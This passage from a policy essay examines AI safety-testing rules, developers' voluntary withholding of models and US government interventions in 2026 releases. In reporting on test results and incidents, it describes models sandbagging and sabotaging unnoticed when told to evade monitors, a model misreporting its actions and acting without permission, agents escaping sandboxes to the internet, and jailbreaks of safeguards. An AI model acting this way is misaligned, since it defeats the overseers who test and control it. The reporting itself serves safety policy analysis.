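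Ren and colleagues also found that firms tended to treat the regulator's minimum as their target. One interviewee tested a government chatbot by trying to make it produce any of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms on an official list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said regulators were unlikely to single out her firm when violations were common. The firm would avoid being the least compliant on safety, she said, but "we'll aim to be the second least". A fixed list sets a clear standard but gives companies little reason to look for dangers that are not on it.

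The study shows that these pressures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The researchers found many participants through personal contacts, and more than half of all participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. Most of the work concerned harmful content rather than weapons or cyberattacks. A large frontier developer with a separate assessment team may resist such pressure better, though it also has more money at stake in each launch. If weak tests are a problem at such developers, then soon after each release outside testers should keep finding serious dangers that the company's own report missed.

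Developers can also avoid a test by keeping a model under the threshold that triggers it. A company planning to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOPs could stay within California's threshold of 10²⁶ by cutting training compute by about 9%, and might lose little capability. It could recover some of the loss by letting the model reason for longer about each question, since that compute does not count toward a training threshold.

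*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar incentive in rules about how openly a company shares its AI model. In the paper, a company avoids a penalty if its model is open enough to pass a legal threshold. Depending on the costs, the company's best choice may be to make the model just open enough to pass, or not to release it at all. The paper does not cover safety testing, but a computing threshold gives developers a comparable reason to stay just below it. If they did, an unusual number of models would cluster slightly below the threshold, though outsiders might struggle to see this because companies often keep their training figures secret.

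A new rule can also lead developers to release models earlier. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a company could avoid its transparency report for a new model by launching in December 2026. The incentive is probably small, since California already requires a similar report. The incentive would be much stronger before a law that made release conditional on test results, especially if the law exempted models already on the market. A burst of launches before the start date, with shorter testing than usual and few launches afterwards, would suggest that the rule had made some releases less safe.

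### Rules that displace voluntary effort

A weak rule can reduce safety even when every company obeys it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Each company can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from the final product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either or both.

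Suppose that the companies split the revenue equally and have the same costs, set at 1 in the model. With no rule, the developer brings the product's safety to 0.25, and the specialist raises it to 0.50. Now suppose the regulator requires only the specialist to meet a minimum of 0.38. The developer stops spending on safety, because the specialist has to make up the difference and can still earn a profit. The specialist then raises safety only to the required minimum, so the rule lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.38.

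Minimum standards for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles from its original level and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. They could not rely on a private promise to meet these levels, because the specialist moves last and would save money by stopping below 1.

The backfire result needs some strong assumptions: customers pay more for a safer product, the companies share revenue, each extra unit of safety costs more than the last, everyone complies, and the regulator can measure safety as a single number. The first assumption is doubtful for the catastrophic risks that frontier testing targets. A customer might pay for a chatbot that gives reliable medical advice, but has less reason to pay for one that refuses to help somebody else make a pathogen. If safety brought in no revenue, the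 companies in the model would not provide any voluntarily, so a weak rule could not lead them to provide less.

Laufer and colleagues prove that rules can backfire when they apply only to the specialist. Laws such as the EU AI Act and SB 53 put their frontier duties on the developer of the original model, so the result is not evidence that those laws make models less safe. It is a better argument against requiring hospitals and app makers to test their products while leaving the underlying model unregulated.

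A developer that expects the government to test its model might also cut back its own testing. The backfire model does not cover this case, and the developer would risk official testers finding a problem late, when it is expensive to fix. Researchers could look for this effect by checking whether companies' assessment teams shrink or start work later once official testing begins.

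## Whether developers hold models back after their own tests

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. No law required the staged release. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from 2026, treats GPT-2 as the start of a pattern in which AI companies talk up the danger of their models around product launches and fundraising.

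Developers have since tied such decisions to written policies and more demanding tests. A mandate should be judged against how often developers hold models back voluntarily and what they lose by doing so.

### Safeguards added as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In one of the company's trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the danger threshold in its safety framework, the responsible scaling policy, though it had not determined that the model had done so. It therefore launched the model with classifiers that blocked a narrow range of requests about weapons, and with tighter security around the weights.

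OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires it to sufficiently minimise the risks of a model at the High level before deploying it. At the next level, Critical, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI later said it had set out stronger safeguards, more testing and extra security controls for biology in June 2025, as its models approached the High level.

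These two launches are good evidence of voluntary caution because both came before the EU began requiring tests in August 2025. The companies may have been preparing for that requirement, but nobody could yet fine them for ignoring it.

The caution also cost the companies fairly little money. Neither announced a delay, and few customers pay for a chatbot to answer questions about pathogens. A developer willing to block a narrow set of requests might still refuse to give up a profitable launch.

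### Mythos and Astra

Cybersecurity is a harder test of a developer's caution, because many customers want a model that can find software flaws. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that the White House began considering mandatory reviews in response to Mythos, so Anthropic restricted access without an official order to do so.

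Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the public in June with strong safeguards, according to Mowshowitz in his newsletter *AI #172*. The public part of the hold therefore lasted about two months. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches, which quotes this post, adds that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement.

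OpenAI has published more about the tests behind its decisions on GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to qualify:

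- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks based on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user full control.

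Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that it was slowing the model's release. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for what it called "several weeks", then released the model on 3 September, about four weeks after the first warning. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A small group of testers got those abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

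OpenAI also tested the repaired model on its set of cyber jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch the requests the model doesn't refuse. Another test used the hardest tasks from the exercise in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and gave the model a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. With the usual production safeguards off for both models, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of runs and Astra in none.

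OpenAI released Astra despite a worrying test result. *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI argued that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra generally broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor. That argument is reasonable, but if a model can hide its abilities, its other test results are also less reliable, including the reassuring ones.

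### A cancelled release

The clearest case of withholding came a few weeks later. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it said that it would not. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users honestly which actions it had taken. It was also more likely to continue a task without asking permission, and at times it used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks by itself, so customers would probably have wanted it.

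*OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The article describes the decision as a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI scrapped the release and turned to making later, more capable models safer. If Zeff is right, OpenAI withheld this model, although users may get most of its abilities in a successor.

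This case is stronger than the others because OpenAI had a planned date, got a test result and then changed its plan. It also complicates the argument for a mandate, because the review in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill might have cleared a model that OpenAI's own staff rejected. That review would look for dangerous capabilities, while GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were dishonesty and a tendency to exceed its instructions.

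Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, similarly said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His statement is weak evidence without the test results and the original launch date.

### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training in 2026, which can delay a release long before its date is set. OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the incident and the early evidence about Astra, so a test result was only part of the reason. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it had reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*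 (Nolan, 2026).

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training.

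The company announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported other weaknesses that they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate pilot review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

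Amodei announced Anthropic's latest delay on 30 November. The company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In his essay, quoted in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the delay is meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights, and denies that any incident prompted it. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

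Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved technical staff to safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable.

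Developers may be withholding more models than these announcements reveal. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too powerful to release safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* includes an Anthropic spokesperson's reply that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

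### Other reasons to hold a model back

Test results were rarely the only plausible reason for these decisions.

| Case | Trigger | Who tested | Response | Duration | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out help with biological weapons | Anthropic, with outside experts | Classifiers and tighter security | No announced delay | Reputation; expected regulation |
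| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | OpenAI could not rule out help for novices in biology | OpenAI, with outside experts | Stronger biological safeguards | No announced delay | Reputation; expected regulation |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Anthropic | Access for selected organisations | About two months in public, four by Amodei's account | High running costs; marketing |
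| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical cyber capability | OpenAI, with expert-led tests | Slower release; public version refuses advanced cyber requests | "Several weeks" | The Hugging Face incident; political pressure |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Dishonesty and exceeding instructions | OpenAI | Cancelled release | Indefinite | Political pressure; a better model on the way |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns, according to Zuckerberg | Unclear | Delayed release | Unclear | Unclear |
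| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | A higher internal standard, with no specific test result | Not applicable | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Marketing; investor relations |

Running costs are the best alternative explanation for the Mythos restriction. *AI #162*, discussing a leak about the model, quotes Anthropic as calling it "very expensive" to serve and saying it was working on efficiency before any general release. A company short of computing power has a reason to limit access regardless of its test results. But cost doesn't explain why Anthropic gave access to defenders first, when it could have sold it to the highest bidders, or why it put strong safeguards on Fable 5. Safety probably influenced who got the model and in what form, though cost may have affected the timing.

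Tech Trenches argues most strongly for the marketing explanation in the case of Anthropic's training delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when the work is good enough. It kept releasing products in the meantime, with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The company sold shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei published his essay 11 days later.

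The same blog post contains evidence that Anthropic did not invent the delay. The prospectus for the share offering, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and listed it among the risks to investors. A false statement in a prospectus could expose the company to legal action. Warning buyers that safety measures may reduce revenue also makes advertising less effective.

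The company's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WPXI reports. The rise is not clear evidence that investors didn't expect the delay to cost much, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy the shares.

Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but says that at other times it does not, and that events sometimes force its decision.

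Political pressure is a better rival explanation for OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI announced the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and a week after its own training had gone wrong. Without that pressure, the company might have released the model with a warning, since it had released Astra on 3 September despite the poor monitoring results. The comparison is imperfect because Astra's problems appeared mainly when testers asked for them, while GPT-6.1 Astra's appeared in tests of how well it follows human wishes.

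The law may also have played a part by then, because SB 53 had made large developers' published frameworks enforceable in California. OpenAI (2026) says that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements, and it cited that framework to explain its treatment of Astra. Company policy is therefore the most likely direct cause, but the Astra cases are weaker evidence than the two 2025 cases of what developers do without a law.

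### What the companies' policies require

A developer that held back one model may still release the next, and the companies' written policies give little assurance that it won't. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* calls the change striking. Anthropic still restricted Mythos two months later, so it could act cautiously without the promise, but nobody could have counted on it to do so.

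By November, Amodei was asking for a law that would block developers from training or deploying models that pass certain thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Such a law would resemble the pledge his company had abandoned, but it would also apply to the company's rivals.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which was still on the company's website in June 2026, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

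Relaxing safeguards after a rival's release may add little risk, because attackers can already use the rival's model. Suppose that model raises the yearly chance of a major cyberattack from 1% to 3%. If OpenAI then relaxed its own safeguards, the chance might rise only to 3.2%, and the company could call that increase insignificant. But if ten developers reasoned this way and each added 0.2 points, together they would add as much risk as the first careless release. The duty to keep stronger safeguards than the rival limits this decline, but safeguards could still fall to just above those of the least careful company.

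OpenAI also had considerable freedom to decide what its top threshold required. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not specify the level of assurance required. It also argues that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. When Astra approached the Critical level in 2026, OpenAI was still setting higher safety and security requirements for its largest training runs. A group of company leaders reviews the evidence and recommends whether a model is safe enough to deploy, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

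This looseness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its ideal policy sets a required level of protection for each level of danger and commits the company to pause if it cannot provide that protection. For example, a hypothetical company might promise not to launch a model that helps novices complete 30% of the steps towards making a pathogen until experts have spent 200 hours attacking the model without finding a universal jailbreak.

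The 12 policies scored from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Even a company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision. Companies also tended to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification.

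These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. The standard is also demanding for a young industry. It comes from an earlier proposal by a team that included Siméon Campos, who also helped do the scoring. Several companies, including Anthropic, have since changed their policies. But the finding about "may consider" does not depend on the scoring method. That wording also limits what California can enforce, because a company that promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without breaking its promise.

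Companies have also been slow to publish their test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that normally summarises safety tests, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. OpenAI issued no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. The companies may have run tests and acted on the results, but outsiders could not check this before people started using the models.

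If SB 53's reporting duty is working, large developers should have stopped leaving a delay between releasing a model and publishing its report after January 2026. Researchers could measure that more easily than a change in how cautious the companies are.

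## What happened when the US government intervened in releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market with an export-control order and held up the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a request to the company. These are the clearest cases so far of officials changing a release. They are weaker evidence of how a testing mandate would affect releases, because officials improvised both interventions and no law had required the tests.

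### Testing by agreement

The government already ran a voluntary testing programme. On 5 May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as a proper capability evaluation requires. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

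OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the centre since 2024 and renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though it does not count Meta.

NIST gave no example of an evaluation that had changed a release. It described the aims as sharing information and encouraging "voluntary product improvements". A company might have withheld an unreleased model after CAISI's tests, or might not have finished it. The figure of 40 therefore shows that official testers had good access, but is little evidence of whether developers acted on the results.

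CAISI was also politically vulnerable. It had no permanent basis in law, and its director, Chris Fall, had taken over after the administration pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job. Tom's Hardware cites a *Washington Post* report that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. The day before CAISI announced the new agreements, news outlets reported that the administration was considering mandatory review of models before release. The companies must have negotiated the agreements before those reports appeared, but they may already have known that officials were discussing something stricter.

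### The order of 2 June

The administration settled on a voluntary review and then shortened it. Early drafts of the order gave the government 90 days of access to a model before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Some officials had become more worried after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Wall Street executives in April to discuss Mythos's risks to the financial system, according to a *Financial Times* article summarised in Traders Union's *White House delay on AI testing order raises regulatory risk*.

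Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May with technology executives beside him, but cancelled the event. Newsday reports that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed it on 2 June without a ceremony, with the review period shortened to 30 days. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the May draft nearly identical to the final order, so the shorter review may have been the main change. Politico described it as a victory for the AI industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

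Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), national security agencies had 60 days to design the review. It was to work as follows:

1. The agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building passes that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, and a model that does becomes a "covered frontier model".
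3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports usually describe it as 30 days before public release. If a developer gives a model to the government on 1 September and to its partners on 1 October, and the partners then have exclusive access for four weeks, the public gets it on 29 October, 58 days after the review began. The order doesn't limit the length of the partners' stage, so a developer that follows every step could delay a public launch by much more than a month.

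The order covers only cyber capabilities and sets out no response if a model performs alarmingly well on the tests. Its ban on creating a licensing requirement applies only to the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Officials could therefore promise that the review would not become a licence and still restrict a model under export law, as they did ten days later.

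The companies welcomed the order. TechRadar's *New Trump executive order requests AI companies 'voluntarily' allow the White House* quotes a Google executive calling it "an important step forward" and Altman saying it "gets the balance right".

### Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and well before the agencies had designed the review. It also offered the same underlying model, without the cyber safeguards, as Mythos 5 to the small group of organisations in Project Glasswing. Fable's classifiers redirected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

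Testers, including the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, had spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A bug bounty, in which outsiders earn money for reporting flaws, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent Fable harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. However, UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test. Anthropic disclosed this result and still launched the model.

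Fable passed its tests only in a loose sense, because nobody had set a pass mark. Anthropic judged the safeguards strong enough, and no official stopped the launch. *Certified Safe* proposes an approval regime under which UK AISI's partial success would probably have led to more testing before the launch.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

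The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models, had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Adversarial testing therefore led to the recall, but a business partner did the testing, and officials acted on the result after the model's public release.

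#### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The directive cited national security powers but gave no details of the security concern. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) attributes the controls to fears that foreign adversaries would use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure.

Anthropic objected that attackers could already do the same things with other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it names could reproduce the single demonstration attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On those results, the bypass added almost no danger, and attackers still had several substitutes after Fable was recalled.

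Anthropic ran those tests itself, had a strong interest in the outcome, and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Officials might reasonably have worried that someone would extend a minor bypass to reach those abilities, which Haiku does not have. That worry would justify suspending the model for a few days while experts checked. It is harder to see why the check needed more than two weeks, unless officials had evidence they did not share.

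Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. An example with invented numbers illustrates the argument. If 200 skilled teams attack a new model, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding some narrow bypass in the first month, the chance that at least one team succeeds is about 98%.

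chance that at least one team succeeds = 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Almost any model would fail that standard, including one much safer than its predecessors. A workable rule would have to account for how much harm a bypass makes possible. Anthropic still wanted officials to have the power to block releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

#### What Anthropic changed

According to TechCentral, the government let some American organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, came back first, although only for organisations that officials trusted. It was still limited to a small group of American organisations on 9 July.

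Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the method in Amazon's report and pass requests that use it to Opus 4.8. It did not change the core model, The Tech Portal notes. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding.

That figure covers one known method, so it is weak evidence about the next one. Even for this method, a 99% block rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic answers that the few responses that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. It also keeps business customers' data for 30 days to look for repeated attempts.

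There are other reasons to doubt that the new classifier made the public much safer. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, the classifier can't have added much. Blocked requests also go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws, though that model's own safeguards might stop it. The classifier's main effect may have been to give officials something specific to point to when they lifted the controls.

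Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, and in exchange Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By its own account, Anthropic also offered the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised staff to work alongside official testers and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but Trump's order had left such commitments optional, and Anthropic was now making them under pressure.

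Amazon, Microsoft and Google also joined Anthropic in drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on at least the first. An agreed scale might have helped officials decide in hours whether the report justified a recall, but the developers were writing the scale themselves and had not proposed a score at which a model should be withdrawn.

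#### Other explanations for the order

The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had lost its Pentagon business and was fighting the government in court. That history makes it more plausible that officials treated the company harshly. So does the way they issued the order, which arrived on a Friday evening, without details, after Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the government for weeks. But two weeks later the administration restricted a model from OpenAI, a company it was on much better terms with. Hostility to Anthropic may therefore better explain how officials acted than why they intervened.

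Without the order, Anthropic would almost certainly have kept Fable on sale, so the government caused the withdrawal. The order's effect on the model's safeguards is less certain. Anthropic updates its classifiers as people report new jailbreaks, and it might have blocked Amazon's method anyway while customers kept using the model.

The case also affects companies' incentive to cooperate with official testers. If weeks of joint testing do not protect a company from a recall over a minor finding, companies have less to gain from involving the government early. But a company that has seen a rival lose its best product for 19 days may decide that surprising officials is too risky.

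### GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before launching it. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the government had requested the limited release and OpenAI had told officials who the partners were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback.

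Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners had access to the model while CAISI evaluated it, and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Lutnick, Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, took part. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. The administration then approved a broad release, and OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

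OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and people defending their networks. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Yet the June order, which he had praised at the start of the month, already gave officials a role in choosing early users. He may have expected to consult the government about a list, then found that customers needed its clearance.

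#### How voluntary the delay was

OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and no public evidence shows that officials threatened it. They may not have needed to, because the Commerce Department had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two models. OpenAI said it agreed because this was the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning makes sense only if OpenAI thought refusing might delay the model longer.

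OpenAI had other reasons to stay on good terms with officials. It was discussing a possible government stake in the company and had confidentially filed for a share offering. An export-control order would have damaged both the talks and the offering. OpenAI's response to the request is therefore weak evidence of what a purely voluntary scheme would achieve with a developer that had nothing to fear or gain from the government.

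Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, quoted by Roytburg and Nolan, criticized the administration's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing powers. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, complained that it had no consistent rules or firm limits. Under such a system, a company has no published criteria to meet and no clear way to appeal an unfavorable decision. Several of the bills in Congress would replace requests like this one with a compulsory review.

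#### How much the government delayed the model

The public waited 13 days, but the government may not have caused the whole delay. OpenAI said that one reason for a phased release was uncertainty about the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models in the series. Still, it had concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. In tests on two browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

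The company also planned to continue testing during the preview. It had already spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. Roytburg and Nolan report that human testers were to attack the model for another two weeks before the launch. OpenAI released the model almost exactly when those two weeks ended. The company may have planned the extra testing regardless, in which case the government's request added little delay, or it may have used the time for testing because officials had made it wait.

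The request also held back two cheaper models. One of them, Terra, cost half as much as GPT-5.5, which was already public, and performed about as well. OpenAI reported that all three models had improved at cyberattacks, so officials may have had some reason to include Terra. But if Sol was their main concern, the review also delayed a less worrying product, which is the kind of delay that opponents of a veto predict.

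It is also unclear whether the review made GPT-5.6 safer. Altman said officials raised concerns, but Quartz does not report a specific change to the model or its safeguards. So although the case is good evidence that an official request can restrict access, it does little to show that such a request can improve what the public eventually gets.

### The August framework and later launches

The agencies finished designing the voluntary review on time, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News) reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the review. Companies could read a draft at a meeting the next day. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the administration did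 not release the draft to the public or disclose the measures it would use or when testing would start. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework for the review.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to avoid detection, and detailed test results might help attackers. But officials could publish how a company submits a model, how long each stage usually takes and what happens after a bad result without revealing the tests or detailed results. Outsiders would need those facts to tell whether the framework changes releases.

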